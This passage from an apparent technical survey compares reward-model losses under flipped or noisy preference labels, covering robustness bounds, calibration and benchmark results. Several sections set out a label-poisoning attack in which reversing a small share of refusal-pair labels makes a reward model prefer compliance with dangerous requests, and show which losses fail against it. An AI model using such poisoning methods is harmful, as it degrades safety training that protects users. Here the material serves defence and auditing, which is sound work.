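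This advantage disappears when a dataset doesn't record who labeled what. In their main experiments, Cao and colleagues had no annotator identities, so they treated all labels as coming from one annotator. The slope, w − σ(z), then equals that of the mixture likelihood with ε = 1 − η, except that the method updates ε during training. With η = 0.9, the slope at z = −4 is 0.12 whether the label is right or wrong.

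When the reliability is above one half, w is greater than σ(z), so each update still pushes toward the recorded label, only more weakly. This contradicts Cao and colleagues, who write that a low w reverses the direction of training, toward the true preference.

With training data built from UltraFeedback's prompts, RE-PO raised DPO's length-adjusted win rate on AlpacaEval 2 from 28.5% to 35.5% for Mistral-7B and from 40.8% to 44.1% for Llama-3-8B. The Mistral-7B result depended heavily on the starting value for reliability. Starting at 0.99, 0.75 or 0.55 instead of 0.9 gave win rates between 30.9% and 31.4%, less than half of the improvement.

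They also used MultiPref, a dataset that identifies its 227 annotators. Win rates rose from 28.8% to 31.8% with Mistral and from 36.7% to 41.1% with Llama. The baseline was ordinary DPO, so the comparison doesn't separate the benefit of using a separate reliability for each annotator from that of the mixture likelihood.

In theory, the method finds each annotator's true reliability if the model's probabilities already match those of careful judges. Cao and colleagues acknowledge that a badly misaligned starting model could assign high confidence to wrong labels. In a test with artificial errors, the estimates closely followed the true rates, even though the model was only approximately calibrated.

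A single reliability score can't describe an annotator who is careful on most questions and dishonest on one topic. If refusals appear in 5% of a contractor's pairs and the contractor reverses only those labels, the contractor's reliability is 95%, higher than that of many honest annotators.

### What a bounded loss protects against

Statisticians measure resistance to bad data in two ways. Influence is how much adding a very small amount of bad data changes a result. The breakdown point is the smallest share of the data an attacker must control to make the result arbitrarily bad. An attacker can move an average any distance by changing one value, but must change about half the values to do the same to a median.

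A bounded loss limits the effect of planted labels on the training objective. The sigmoid and fidelity losses lie between 0 and 1, so reversing a label changes the loss on that pair by at most 1. If an attacker reverses a fraction *a* of the labels, each reward model's average loss changes by at most *a*. The model with the lowest average loss on the altered data therefore has an average loss on the original labels at most 2*a* above the lowest possible, whichever labels the attacker chose. If the attacker reverses 1% of the labels, that limit is 0.02.

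The logistic loss has no such limit. Xie and colleagues found that a label changes the network's weights more when the two responses are very different. An attacker who can write responses as well as label them could also exploit this effect.

But average loss can stay low even when a model misorders every pair in a small group. Suppose a dataset has 100,000 pairs, and in 1,000 of them one response refuses a dangerous request and careful judges always prefer the refusal. An attacker reverses 600 of these labels, or 0.6% of the dataset. The guarantee allows average loss to rise by 0.012, which is enough to misorder every refusal pair. A reward model that can recognize refusals will misorder them all, because 60% of the labels in the group are reversed. The logistic, sigmoid and fidelity losses all lead to this ranking.

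If the attacker reverses only 400 of the 1,000, a flexible model still ranks refusals higher under all three losses. The ranking depends on the majority label among pairs that the network treats alike, and an attacker who knows which behavior to target can change that majority by reversing few labels.

### Breakdown points for ranking

Werner (2021), in *Quantitative robustness of instance ranking problems*, adapts the breakdown point to models that rank items by a weighted sum of features. A large weight doesn't necessarily harm a ranking, because multiplying all scores by 100 leaves the order unchanged. Werner therefore counts a breakdown when the attacker flips the sign of every nonzero weight, which can reverse the ranking.

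For losses that grow without limit, an attacker needs to change at most p + 1 items, where p is the number of features, provided p is at least 2 and items clearly outnumber features. With 10 features and 10,000 items, that is 11 items, or 0.11%. For a fixed number of features, the share approaches zero as the dataset grows.

A bounded loss is much more robust. With a single feature and a large dataset, the attacker must alter about 29% of the items. This is less than half because each altered item affects every pair that contains it, so altering 29% of the items leaves only 0.71² ≈ 50% of the pairs untouched.

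These results assume an attacker who can change an item's features and rating at will. Someone who can only reverse labels on existing pairs has less power, so the figures don't apply directly to preference data. They fit a dataset built from ratings more closely, because one rating there affects several pairs. The results also concern reversing an entire ranking, which is much harder than making a model dislike refusals.

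### R3M caps the slope

Bukharin, Hong and colleagues (2024), in *Robust Reinforcement Learning from Corrupted Human Feedback*, assume that a few labels are outliers and give each pair an extra term δ to explain them. Their method, R3M, minimizes

−log σ(z + δ) + λ|δ|.

When the model strongly disagrees with a label, a positive δ can account for it without changing the scores. The penalty λ, between 0 and 1, makes most of these terms zero. The best δ has a simple formula:

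δ = max(log(1/λ − 1) − z, 0).

Substituting this back into the loss shows that R3M uses the logistic loss with its slope capped at λ. The loss is still unbounded, and the slope stays at λ however much higher the model scores the rejected response than the preferred one.

The table compares the size of this slope with that of several other losses, using λ = 0.3 for R3M and η = 0.9 for RE-PO with a single annotator. The squared loss is the one *SquareχPO* uses. The last column shows how many correct labels at z = 4 cancel one wrong label at z = −4.

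| Loss | z = −8 | z = −4 | z = 0 | z = 4 | Correct labels needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic | 1.000 | 0.982 | 0.500 | 0.018 | 55 |
| R3M | 0.300 | 0.300 | 0.300 | 0.018 | 17 |
| RE-PO | 0.003 | 0.124 | 0.400 | 0.016 | 8 |
| Squared loss on probabilities | 0.001 | 0.035 | 0.250 | 0.001 | 55 |
| Sigmoid | 0.0003 | 0.018 | 0.250 | 0.018 | 1 |

Bukharin and colleagues prove that the error in the learned rewards shrinks to zero if the number of outliers grows more slowly than the dataset. For example, 100 outliers among 10,000 pairs could grow to 1,000 among a million, but a constant 1% would not meet this condition.

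The theorem sets the penalty to 1/n in a formula that averages the loss over n pairs, which is the same as λ = 1 in the formula above. At that value the cap has no effect and every δ is zero, so the theorem describes the ordinary logistic loss and doesn't show that R3M beats it.

The experiments are better evidence. In the one closest to a deliberate attack, a program labeled pairs of simulated robot movements and then reversed the labels on the pairs with the widest gaps in true reward. The table gives the trained robot's reward as a share of what it earned when trained on the true reward, averaged over 10 runs.

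| Labels reversed | HalfCheetah, logistic | HalfCheetah, R3M | Ant, logistic | Ant, R3M | Hopper, logistic | Hopper, R3M |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6.25% | 0.94 | 0.90 | 0.88 | 0.92 | 0.19 | 0.29 |
| 12.5% | 0.84 | 0.87 | 0.75 | 0.82 | 0.15 | 0.19 |
| 25% | 0.09 | 0.21 | 0.21 | 0.26 | 0.08 | 0.16 |

With 25% of labels reversed, both methods failed on all three tasks. Results on Hopper were already poor at 6.25%. The logistic loss had reached 0.62 on Hopper when labels were drawn from Bradley-Terry probabilities and none were deliberately reversed. R3M was ahead in eight of the nine comparisons, but many of the differences were small compared with the variation between runs.

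Bukharin and colleagues also applied R3M to DPO with Llama-2 7B. With no errors added to the data, it raised the win rate against the starting model from 59.9% to 64.1% on HH and from 57.7% to 62.1% on TL;DR. Training with DPO, removing the lowest-margin pairs and retraining reached 62.6% on TL;DR but only 55.1% on HH, and took twice the compute.

The outlier terms were positive for 1.2% of pairs in HH and 10.8% in TL;DR. Bukharin and colleagues take this as a sign that TL;DR may contain more errors, but the percentages depend on λ and the spread of the margins, so neither is a reliable estimate of the error rate.

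### Squared loss on probabilities

The squared loss in *SquareχPO*, (1 − σ(z))², is bounded, and its slope returns to zero when the model strongly disagrees with a label.

Even so, canceling one wrong label at z = −4 takes 55 correct labels at z = 4, as with the logistic loss. For a single pair, both losses are lowest when the model's probability for a response equals the share of recorded labels that favor it, so both reproduce any errors in that share. But under the squared loss, a misclick on an obvious pair has less effect on the ranking of close pairs, because a wrong label at z = −4 produces a gradient only 14% as large as a label at z = 0, compared with 196% under the logistic loss.

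The theory covers a kind of corruption that statisticians call Huber contamination. Each label has a probability α of coming from an arbitrary bad source instead of a careful judge. For n comparisons, the trained policy falls short of the policy it is compared with by at most a constant times

1/√n + √α.

More data shrinks the first term but not the second. Reducing the second term by half requires a quarter as many bad labels.

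The constant in front is large because it includes e^(2R), where R is the range of possible true rewards. With R = 4, this factor is about 3,000, although no policy can fall short by more than 4. Ignoring the remaining constants, the bound is informative only if fewer than about two labels in a million are bad. *SquareχPO* is a theoretical paper, so it is unclear how the loss performs in practice.

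The bad source can choose any label, but chance determines which pairs it controls. The model doesn't cover a contractor who reverses the label on every refusal, because the probability of a bad label is then 100% on those pairs and 0% on the rest.

### Losses whose slope returns to zero

In *Scalable Valuation of Human Feedback through Provably Robust Model Alignment*, Fujisawa, Adachi and Osborne (2025) aim to make the influence of a wrong label fall to zero as the label becomes more extreme, which statisticians call the redescending property. They prove that DPO lacks this property. The standard DPO objective minimizes the KL divergence, a measure of the difference between two distributions that is very sensitive to contaminated data. Their method, Hölder-DPO, uses the more robust Hölder divergence instead. They prove that Hölder-DPO has the redescending property and also use the method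 to identify mislabeled pairs.

The slopes of the sigmoid loss, the fidelity loss, the mixture likelihood and the squared loss also return to zero as z falls. R3M's slope doesn't, so an extreme outlier keeps a small but constant influence.

In the comparison by Cao and colleagues, Hölder-DPO had a win rate of 30.1% with Mistral, compared with 28.5% for DPO, and 39.3% with Llama, compared with 40.8% for DPO. The researchers had added no errors to the data, so these results are weak evidence about performance under an attack.

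All these losses treat a label as an outlier only if it contradicts the model's current ranking. At the start of training, every margin is close to zero, so a planted label has as much influence as any other. If planted labels outnumber the correct ones on refusals, the model learns to rank refusals lower. The remaining correct labels then have negative margins, and a redescending loss reduces their influence, which helps preserve the ranking the attacker wanted.

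### Looking for planted labels

Since no loss can detect a planted majority, a developer has to look for one. Auditing random pairs is inefficient. In the example with 600 reversed labels on refusals, an expert who checked 1,000 random pairs would see about 10 refusals and find about 6 of them reversed, among the ordinary mistakes in the other 990. If the expert checked 50 refusal pairs instead, about 30 would be reversed, more than any plausible rate of misclicks could explain.

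Checking each annotator's labels by topic can then show who is responsible. If one contractor reversed the label on every refusal they saw, the developer can remove their labels or have someone else judge the pairs again. An error-rate correction is less useful here. If every refusal loses whatever its quality, the recorded labels contain no information about what a careful judge would prefer. For labels that should favor refusals, μ is then 1 and ν is 0, so the correction divides by zero.

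## Recovering preference probabilities from each loss

A reward model can rank every response correctly and still misestimate how strongly people prefer one to another. Whether a developer can convert the gap between two scores back into a preference probability depends on the loss, because the gap has a different meaning under each one and some losses remove the information needed.

### When order is enough

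Best-of-N selection needs only the order of the scores, but reinforcement learning with a penalty β also depends on the gaps between them. At a flip rate of 20%, the logistic loss shrinks a true gap of 1 to 0.57 and a true gap of 4 to 1.32. A smaller β can't restore both gaps because it would widen them by the same factor.

Gap sizes also matter when a developer adds two rewards. Suppose response A leads response B by 2 on helpfulness and trails by 1.5 on safety, so A should win by 0.5. If 20% of the helpfulness labels and 2% of the safety labels are flipped, the logistic loss fits a helpfulness lead of 0.99 and a safety deficit of 1.42. A then loses by 0.43, even though each reward model ranks the two responses correctly on its own criterion.

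A developer may also want to send close calls to a human expert. With 20% flips, the logistic loss never fits a probability above 80%, so a rule that sends every pair below 80% to the expert would send all of them. A rule that sends the closest tenth of the pairs only needs the gaps to be in the right order, but uneven flip rates can disturb that order. A pair with a clean preference probability of 90% and 30% flips has a recorded share of 66%, while a pair at 75% with 2% flips has a recorded share of 74%, so the clearer preference looks like the closer call.

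Some systems need each score to be a probability on its own. *SWE-RM* (2025), which trains reward models to judge the work of software agents, treats the score as the probability that an attempt succeeded. If attempts that score 0.9 succeed only 70% of the time, their reward during reinforcement learning is 0.2 too high on average. Bradley-Terry scores can't be used this way because only the differences between them matter, as *The Hitchhiker's Guide to System 1 Models* (2026) points out.

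### Proper losses and links

Suppose 70% of judges prefer the first response and a model states a probability x for that preference. A loss is proper if its average is lowest when x is 0.7, and strictly proper if no other x gives an average that low. The squared error is strictly proper. Its average is 0.21 at x = 0.7 and 0.30 at x = 1. The absolute error isn't proper, because its average is 0.42 at x = 0.7 and 0.30 at x = 1, so minimizing it leads the model to overstate the majority.

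The sigmoid and squared losses are both bounded. The sigmoid loss, σ(−z) = 1 − σ(z), is the absolute error of the model's probability, and the squared loss, (1 − σ(z))², is the square of that error.

A reward model produces score gaps instead of probabilities, so it also needs a link, a function that converts one into the other. In *Composite Binary Losses*, Mark Reid and Robert Williamson show how to find the link for any smooth loss that depends only on the margin. Let s be the share of recorded labels that favor the first response, and g the gap by which the model scores it higher. The average loss is lowest when the pushes from the two kinds of label balance:

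s × (push at margin g) = (1 − s) × (push at margin −g).

Solving for s gives

s = (push at −g) / (push at g + push at −g).

If a loss is proper under any link, it is proper under this one, and any other conversion gives inconsistent probabilities.

The ratio of the two pushes, which earlier sections used to calculate how many correct labels cancel one wrong label, also gives the odds that a gap represents. A gap of 4 represents odds of 55 to 1, or 98.2%, under the logistic loss, and 7.4 to 1, or 88%, under the fidelity loss. Under the sigmoid loss, every gap represents even odds. If a few correct labels are enough to cancel a wrong one at a given gap, that gap can't also represent near-certainty.

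### What each loss fits at p = 0.9

If careful judges prefer a response 90% of the time and 20% of labels are flipped, the share of labels favoring it is 0.8 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.1 = 0.74. The table gives the reward gap that minimizes each loss for this pair alone. The true gap is 2.20.

| Loss | Fitted gap g | σ(g) | Formula that returns the recorded share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic | 1.05 | 0.74 | σ(g) |
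| Probit, rescaled | 1.09 | 0.75 | Φ(g/1.702) |
| Squared loss on probabilities | 1.05 | 0.74 | σ(g) |
| Label smoothing, ε = 0.2 | 0.59 | 0.64 | (σ(g) − 0.2)/0.6 |
| Mixture likelihood, ε = 0.2 | 2.20 | 0.90 | 0.2 + 0.6σ(g) |
| Fidelity | 2.09 | 0.89 | σ(g/2) |
| Hinge | 1 | 0.73 | none |
| Ramp | 1 or more | 0.73 or more | none |
| Sigmoid | infinite | 1 | none |

The logistic, probit and squared losses all fit the recorded share of 74%. The mixture likelihood fits the clean probability, but only because the developer supplied the flip rate.

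The hinge loss has a best gap of 1 for any majority, so the closeness of σ(1) to 0.74 here is a coincidence. With the hinge, ramp and sigmoid losses, the best gap indicates only whether the share is above or below one half. Nishimori and colleagues likewise list the hinge loss and all the symmetric losses they tested as unable to recover probabilities.

The fidelity loss comes close to 0.9 because two errors happen to offset each other. Label flips shrink the gap, and the loss then doubles it. At p = 0.99, the errors offset less closely, and the same flip rate gives σ(g) = 0.94.

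A loss that ignores the flip rate can't recover the clean probability in general, because a pair with p = 0.74 and no flips can produce the same distribution of labels as a pair with a higher p and some flips. Reid and Williamson prove a formal version of this: when labels are flipped, every strictly proper loss has its lowest expected value at the probability of the label after flips. Symmetric losses avoid this problem because they don't fit a probability.

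All these values assume that the network hasn't memorized individual labels.

### Fidelity and generalized cross-entropy

With hard labels and P = σ(g), the average fidelity loss on a pair is

s(1 − √P) + (1 − s)(1 − √(1 − P)).

Setting its slope with respect to P to zero gives

√(P/(1 − P)) = s/(1 − s).

The fitted odds are the square of the recorded odds, so the fitted log-odds are twice as large. At a recorded share of 0.7, the odds are 2.33, their square is 5.44, and the model's predicted probability is 0.84. Halving the score gap before applying σ recovers 0.7. For reinforcement learning, a developer can halve the scores or double β.

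After this conversion, the fidelity loss equals one minus the spherical score, an established rule for grading probability forecasts, so the loss is strictly proper. The conversion is needed only for hard labels.

Generalized cross-entropy, (1 − σ(z)^q)/q, follows the same pattern. Its fitted log-odds are 1/(1 − q) times the recorded log-odds, so σ((1 − q)g) recovers the recorded share.

| q | Factor on log-odds | A 70% share reads as | Gap needed for a 90% share | Correct labels that cancel one wrong label, at margins of ±4 |
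|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (logistic) | 1 | 70% | 2.20 | 55 |
| 0.25 | 1.33 | 76% | 2.93 | 20 |
| 0.5 (fidelity) | 2 | 84% | 4.39 | 7.4 |
| 0.75 | 4 | 97% | 8.79 | 2.7 |
| 1 (sigmoid) | infinite | 100% | infinite | 1 |

A developer can in theory recover the recorded share for any q below 1, but training may stop long before the gap reaches the size that minimizes the loss. At q = 0.75 and a recorded share of 90%, that size is 8.79, but the net gradient has already fallen to about 5% of its starting value when the gap is 4. If training stops there, dividing the model's log-odds by 4 will understate the preference. The larger q is, the more the conversion depends on how long the model trained.

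When q = 2ε, generalized cross-entropy approximately recovers clean probabilities near even odds. Flips multiply the log-odds there by about 1 − 2ε, and the loss divides them by 1 − q, so the two effects cancel. With 20% flips and q = 0.4, a clean probability of 70% gives a fitted probability of 69%, and 80% gives 78%. The match fails for pairs with wide reward gaps, because the fitted probability can't exceed 91%. Setting q this way also requires an estimate of ε, and with that estimate the mixture likelihood would fit all of these probabilities.

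ROPO's mixture of logistic and sigmoid losses also has a link. With P = σ(g), the recorded share is

P(1 + α(1 − P)) / (1 + 2αP(1 − P)).

At α = 14, applying the usual σ formula directly to scores trained with this loss would turn a 74% share into 97%, which is far too confident.

### A bounded loss that needs no conversion

The squared loss on probabilities, (1 − σ(z))², is bounded, and minimizing it still fits σ(z) directly to the recorded share of preferences. Forecasters have used it since 1950 as the Brier score.

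The squared loss is slow to correct the model's own mistakes. With correct labels and the same small step size, it takes about 7 times as many steps as the logistic loss to move a pair from z = −4 to z = 0, and about 170 times as many from z = −8. The fidelity loss takes about 6 and 25 times as many. Preference probabilities are easier to read from a model trained with the squared loss, but the fidelity loss corrects a confidently wrong model faster.

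A different squared loss, (1 − z)², applies to the margin z itself. The gap g that minimizes it is 2s − 1, so (1 + g)/2 recovers the share s. Flipping labels at rate ε multiplies every gap by exactly 1 − 2ε. However, the loss is unbounded, and its best gaps can't exceed 1, so they don't add up across pairs as Bradley-Terry gaps do.

*SquareχPO* shows how to correct the squared loss on probabilities for a known flip rate ε. Its guarantee against corrupted labels also relies on this loss being bounded. To protect privacy, a system flips each annotator's answer at random with probability ε, so nobody can be sure what any one person chose. The method codes the labels as +1 and −1 and multiplies them by 1/(1 − 2ε) before calculating the squared error. At ε = 0.2, the targets become ±1.67. For a pair with a recorded share of 74%, the average target is 1.67 × 0.48 = 0.8, which corresponds to a probability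 of 90%.

Apart from a constant, this is the unbiased correction applied to the squared loss. Unlike the logistic version, it is bounded above and below, and its gradient shrinks toward zero as σ(z) approaches 1. These properties make the combination attractive in theory, but *SquareχPO* doesn't test it in experiments.

*Judging with Confidence* offers indirect evidence for the squared loss. It used reinforcement learning to train AI judges to state the share of people who prefer a response, and a reward based on the Brier score consistently did better than one based on the logarithm. The paper suggests that the logarithm's heavy penalties for extreme errors make training unstable. These judges write out a probability instead of scoring each response separately, so the result may not carry over to reward models.

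### Repairing the probabilities on clean pairs

Formulas are a starting point, because real training rarely reaches the exact minimum and flip rates are never perfectly uniform. A developer can instead measure the relation between gaps and preferences:

1. Have careful judges label a few hundred random pairs, on prompts that the reward model hasn't trained on.
2. On one part of these pairs, fit a curve that turns gaps into probabilities.
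3. On the rest, group the pairs by stated probability and plot the observed share of preferences in each group.

The simplest curve is σ(g/T), which has one parameter, the temperature T. *Process Reward Modeling with Reliability- and Conservatism-Aware Bayesian Belief* (2026) contrasts this temperature scaling with isotonic regression, which fits the best non-decreasing curve without assuming a particular shape. Temperature scaling preserves the order of pairs by confidence and needs little data. With 500 clean pairs whose true gaps are around 2, the sampling error in T is about ±14%. Isotonic regression can fit more complicated distortions, but it needs more pairs and can assign the same probability to many different gaps.

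For a model trained with fidelity loss on clean labels, dividing the score gap by a temperature of 2 ideally recovers the true preference probabilities. No single temperature does this for every gap when a model is trained with logistic loss on labels that are sometimes flipped. For example, at a flip rate of ε = 0.2, a temperature that restores a true gap of 1 turns a true gap of 4 into 2.3, which gives a probability of 91% instead of 98%. The curve (σ(g) − ε)/(1 − 2ε), where g is the model's score gap, corrects this distortion. Like temperature scaling, it has only one parameter, ε, which is fitted to the clean pairs.

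Preference probabilities may be partly recoverable even from a model trained with the sigmoid loss. Early in training, the reward gap grows about 49 times as fast for a pair with 99% of labels favoring one response as for a pair with 51%, so the gaps still contain some information about the probabilities if training stops soon enough. The right curve for converting gaps to probabilities depends on when training stops, so a developer has to refit it for every checkpoint.

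*From Soft Targets to Reward Signals* (2026) shows a good way to split the data. It fitted a separate temperature for each reward scorer on 11,026 pairs, then calculated log loss and Brier score on 11,535 pairs with different prompts.

Temperature scaling can't correct a model's ranking. *Safety-Flag* (2026) tested language models that moderate content and found that all the general-purpose ones were overconfident, with best temperatures between 2.7 and 9.0. Fitting one temperature per model cut calibration error by a factor of 2.8 to 6, but the models were no better at picking out the items a human should review. If flip rates differ by topic, a developer needs a separate calibration curve for each topic to change the ranking.

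### Recalibrating on noisy labels restores the noise

Suppose a reward model correctly predicts a 90% preference probability for a set of pairs, and a developer checks it against ordinary labels, 20% of which are flipped. Only 74% of the labels agree with the model, so it looks overconfident. Fitting a temperature to these pairs gives T = 2.1, which lowers the predicted probability to 74% and undoes any correction the training loss made for flipped labels.

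*How Humans Help LLMs* (2025) recalibrated open reward models because they might be overconfident. It used histogram binning, which groups predictions by their stated probability and replaces each probability with the observed frequency in its group. The groups were fitted on half of the dataset. The recalibrated probabilities therefore describe how often that dataset's labels favor a response, including any labels that are wrong.

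If clean pairs aren't available but the flips are uniform and ε is known, a developer can apply the earlier correction, (f − ε)/(1 − 2ε), to each observed frequency f. Fitting the temperature with the mixture likelihood also accounts for the flips, without grouping the pairs. Neither method corrects a bias that most annotators share.

### How to read a calibration score

The usual summary is expected calibration error (ECE), the average absolute difference between stated and observed frequency across groups, weighted by the number of pairs in each group.

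If every preference pair lists the labeled winner first, the observed frequency is 100% in every group, whatever probabilities the model predicts. *RewardUQ* (2026), a framework for comparing reward models that estimate their own uncertainty, avoids this by including each pair in both orders with opposite labels.

A low ECE doesn't prove that a model is useful. *Know What You Don't Know* (2025) warns that a model can reach an ECE of zero by always predicting the average, which is 50% when each pair appears in both orders. Such a model has a Brier score of 0.25. It is worth reporting both measures, because even perfect probabilities don't bring the Brier score to zero. Small samples also inflate ECE. A perfectly calibrated model tested on 1,000 pairs in ten equal groups would typically show an ECE of about 3%.

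### Measured calibration of reward models

Anthropic's *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* plots accuracy against the score gap between two responses and compares it with the Bradley-Terry curve. Models trained only on helpfulness data were very well calibrated, and those trained on a mixture of helpfulness and harmlessness data were slightly underconfident.

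The plots measure agreement with crowdworkers rather than careful judges, so a logistic reward model that fits its labels well should pass this test even if many of the labels are wrong. The dataset also left out comparisons for which a crowdworker chose the weakest preference rating, so the result doesn't cover the closest comparisons.

The same models were confidently wrong on a few comparisons written to test honesty. In one, the first response admitted being unable to explain US presidential elections, while the second gave a detailed answer with subtle mistakes. The models strongly preferred the second. Their calibration on ordinary test pairs did little to prevent these errors, and the researchers suspected that the human-written responses were too unlike the training data.

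Later measurements use different tests, and their numbers aren't directly comparable:

- *RewardUQ* trained models with 0.6 and 4 billion parameters on UltraFeedback and tested them on RewardBench, a public benchmark. ECE was below 10% for every method. The smaller models mostly stated probabilities near 50% and were slightly overconfident when they went further.
- *Learning Ordinal Probabilistic Reward from Preferences* reports 26.7% for a baseline model and 10.6% and 5.2% for two versions of its own method. It measured calibration on three quality levels (bad, normal and good) instead of on pairs.
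- *WildReward* reached 2.8%, but only after fitting a sigmoid to its score gaps, so the result doesn't show that the raw gaps were calibrated.

Thies, Bengs and colleagues (2026) compared many Bradley-Terry reward models in *Calibrated Preference Learning*, using RewardBench 2, where each prompt has one correct response and three wrong ones. More accurate models tended to be better calibrated. This relationship was strongest for safety and for spotting off-topic responses, and weakest for mathematics and following precise instructions. They suggest that confidence is a weaker sign of correctness in mathematics because one small error can make an answer wrong.

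These results are harder to interpret because the paper's appendix defines a response's probability as its score divided by the sum of the four scores, without the exponential that Bradley-Terry scores require. If the code does the same, adding a constant to every score would change the measured calibration.

*InfAlign* (2024) found that a reward model trained on Anthropic's helpfulness data was miscalibrated on most prompts. This need not contradict the early Anthropic result, because *InfAlign* defines calibration differently. It scored 100 responses to each of 10 prompts and checked whether each score matched the response's rank among them. A reward model can fail that test even if its pairwise probabilities are correct.

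None of these measurements include a reward model trained with the fidelity loss or generalized cross-entropy, so only the derivation supports the conversions for those losses.

Calibration can also fail during reinforcement learning. The Anthropic researchers trusted their scores only within the range they had checked, and saw serious failures as training pushed the policy toward much higher scores. Accuracy also fell when both responses in a pair scored highly, which is the kind of pair an improving policy produces. A developer who relies on the probabilities should therefore collect new clean judgments on the current policy's responses and refit the curve as training proceeds.

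## Comparing losses on language reward models

In theory, bounded losses and the mixture likelihood should limit the damage from wrong labels. How much they help depends on how long a network trains and how many labels it memorizes, so only experiments can show which loss works best for a language reward model. Most published comparisons used data with few wrong labels, and most experiments that added errors tested a new kind of model rather than a new loss.

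### How to run a fair test

An experimenter starts by flipping a known share of the training labels. Real datasets already contain errors, so the final error rate differs from the share flipped. If 10% of labels are already wrong and the experimenter flips a random 20%, some flips correct existing errors and 26% of labels end up wrong. A mixture likelihood set to ε = 0.2 would then undercorrect.

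Some researchers instead replace labels with random ones, half of which are right by chance, so 50% random labels means 25% flips.

The test labels should be clean, because flipping them uniformly at rate ε multiplies differences in measured accuracy by 1 − 2ε. At a flip rate of 16%, a lead of 5 points shrinks to 3.4.

Each loss needs its own learning rate, number of training passes and any extra settings, such as ε or q. The experimenter should choose these using validation labels as noisy as the training labels, because developers rarely have enough clean ones. Pairwise accuracy is a suitable criterion because, unlike loss values, it can be compared across losses. If flips are uniform and there are enough validation pairs, accuracy on noisy labels ranks models the same way as accuracy on clean labels. The rankings may differ when some pairs are more likely to be flipped than others, and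 a realistic test should include such uneven flips.

Margins also need rescaling, because the losses have different slopes at z = 0. Trying several scales for each loss keeps the comparison from favoring a loss that happens to suit the network's initial scores. The sizes of score gaps are comparable between trained models only after each model's gaps are divided by their typical size on the same test pairs.

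Every run should be repeated with new seeds that change the flipped labels, the order of the data and the scoring layer's initial weights. If accuracy has a standard deviation of 1 point between runs, the difference between two five-run averages has a standard error of about 0.6 points, so a 2-point lead would be convincing but a 1-point lead would not.

Finally, the test should include errors concentrated on close pairs. Flipping 38% of labels on the closer half of the pairs and 2% on the other half gives the same average error rate as flipping 20% uniformly, so any difference in the results comes from where the errors fall.

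### What the benchmarks measure

RewardBench contains 2,985 prompts, each with a preferred and a rejected response. *HelpSteer2-Preference* (Wang, Bukharin and colleagues, 2024) describes the benchmark's four categories. Chat pairs a good response with a bad one, and Chat-Hard pairs a great response with a good one. Safety pairs a refusal of an unsafe request with a response that complies, and Reasoning pairs correct and incorrect answers in mathematics and programming. The overall score is the average accuracy across the four categories.

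Chat-Hard scores appear to depend on label quality. Wang and colleagues cite earlier work in which 70-billion-parameter models trained on HH scored 60% or lower, while one trained on the more carefully labeled HelpSteer2 scored above 80%.

RewardBench 2 is harder because, on most prompts, the reward model must score one correct response above three wrong ones. Random guessing succeeds on 25% of such prompts. A model that gets each of the three comparisons right 90% of the time would succeed on about 73% of these prompts if its errors were independent.

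RM-Bench tests whether style misleads a reward model. It has about 1,300 pairs covering chat, mathematics, programming and safety, with each response written in different styles. In the hard setting, the rejected response is longer and better formatted than the preferred one.

A high score on one benchmark doesn't guarantee a high score on another. *PaTaRM* (Jian, Ruan and colleagues, 2025) lists scores for two reward models from the Skywork series. The larger model scores higher on RewardBench (93.8 vs. 92.5) but lower on RM-Bench (67.3 vs. 70.1). The smaller model scores 46.6 on RM-Bench's hard setting, which is worse than random guessing.

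All three benchmarks measure accuracy, not calibration. Multiplying every score by 10 would make a model's predicted probabilities far more extreme without changing its result on any benchmark.

### Skywork's comparison of eight losses

The widest comparison of losses is in *Skywork-Reward* (2024). Liu, Zeng and colleagues trained Gemma-2-27B for two passes on about 80,000 curated pairs, without adding label errors, and tested it on RewardBench. In the table, r₁ and r₂ are the scores of the preferred and rejected responses, m is a target gap between them, and γ, t and T are settings.

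| Loss | Formula | Average | Chat | Chat-Hard | Safety | Reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic | −log σ(z) | 93.8 | 95.8 | 91.4 | 92.0 | 96.1 |
| Logistic with temperature | −log σ(z/T) | 93.7 | 94.3 | 91.7 | 92.7 | 96.3 |
| Focal | −(1 − σ(z))^γ log σ(z) | 93.6 | 94.3 | 91.8 | 92.0 | 96.5 |
| Focal with penalty | −(1 − 2 max(σ(z) − ½, 0))^γ log σ(z) | 93.4 | 93.9 | 91.5 | 92.0 | 96.5 |
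| Hinge | max(0, m − z) | 93.3 | 94.1 | 90.2 | 92.6 | 96.3 |
| Tempered log | (1 − σ(z)^(1−t))/(1 − t), t < 0 | 92.9 | 96.4 | 87.4 | 91.8 | 96.2 |
| Margin squared | (z − m)² | 92.3 | 90.2 | 89.0 | 93.3 | 96.7 |
| Cross-entropy on each response | −log σ(r₁) − log(1 − σ(r₂)) | 87.6 | 74.9 | 87.3 | 94.0 | 94.5 |

Liu and colleagues conclude that the plain logistic loss is best, but the top five losses scored too close together to rank. Adding a temperature only changes the units of the scores, because the network can multiply them all by T. Yet the version with a temperature scored 1.5 points lower on Chat and 0.7 higher on Safety. Differences of this size between other losses could also come from variation between training runs. The average score also has a sampling error of about half a point, and the table doesn't report variation across seeds.

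Cross-entropy is clearly worse. It is the only loss in the table that doesn't depend on the margin alone. It pushes the score of every preferred response above zero and the score of every rejected one below, even though a preference label doesn't indicate how good either response is by itself.

Several of these losses do the opposite of what is needed with noisy labels. Focal loss reduces the weight of pairs that the model confidently ranks in the labeled order, but keeps nearly full weight on pairs it confidently ranks the other way. At γ = 2, a common setting, it takes about 63,000 correct labels at z = 4 to cancel one wrong label at z = −4, compared with 55 under the logistic loss.

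The tempered log is the only bounded margin loss in the table. Its formula is generalized cross-entropy with q = 1 − t, so a negative t puts q above 1, beyond the sigmoid loss. Suppose q = 1.5 and 70% of the labels on a pair favor the first response. If the model starts by scoring that response more than 1.7 below the other, the average gradient widens this gap instead of closing it, because the loss on the majority's labels is almost flat there. Slow correction of the model's mistakes may explain the tempered log's low score on Chat-Hard. The fidelity and sigmoid losses don't have this problem, so the tempered log's result is weak evidence about them.

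### Why curated data cannot settle robustness

Liu and colleagues selected their 80,000 pairs from about 378,000. For 73% of the final pairs, the label came from another reward model, ArmoRM, which scored five responses. The highest-scoring response was marked as preferred and the lowest-scoring one as rejected. For one safety dataset, they kept only adversarial pairs that an earlier version of their model ranked correctly.

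Both steps favor labels that match a reward model's predictions, so the curated data contain few labels that strongly contradict those predictions. Bounded and unbounded losses differ most on such labels. The experiment shows that the logistic loss works well on the curated data, but it does not show how the loss compares with others when 20% of labels are wrong.

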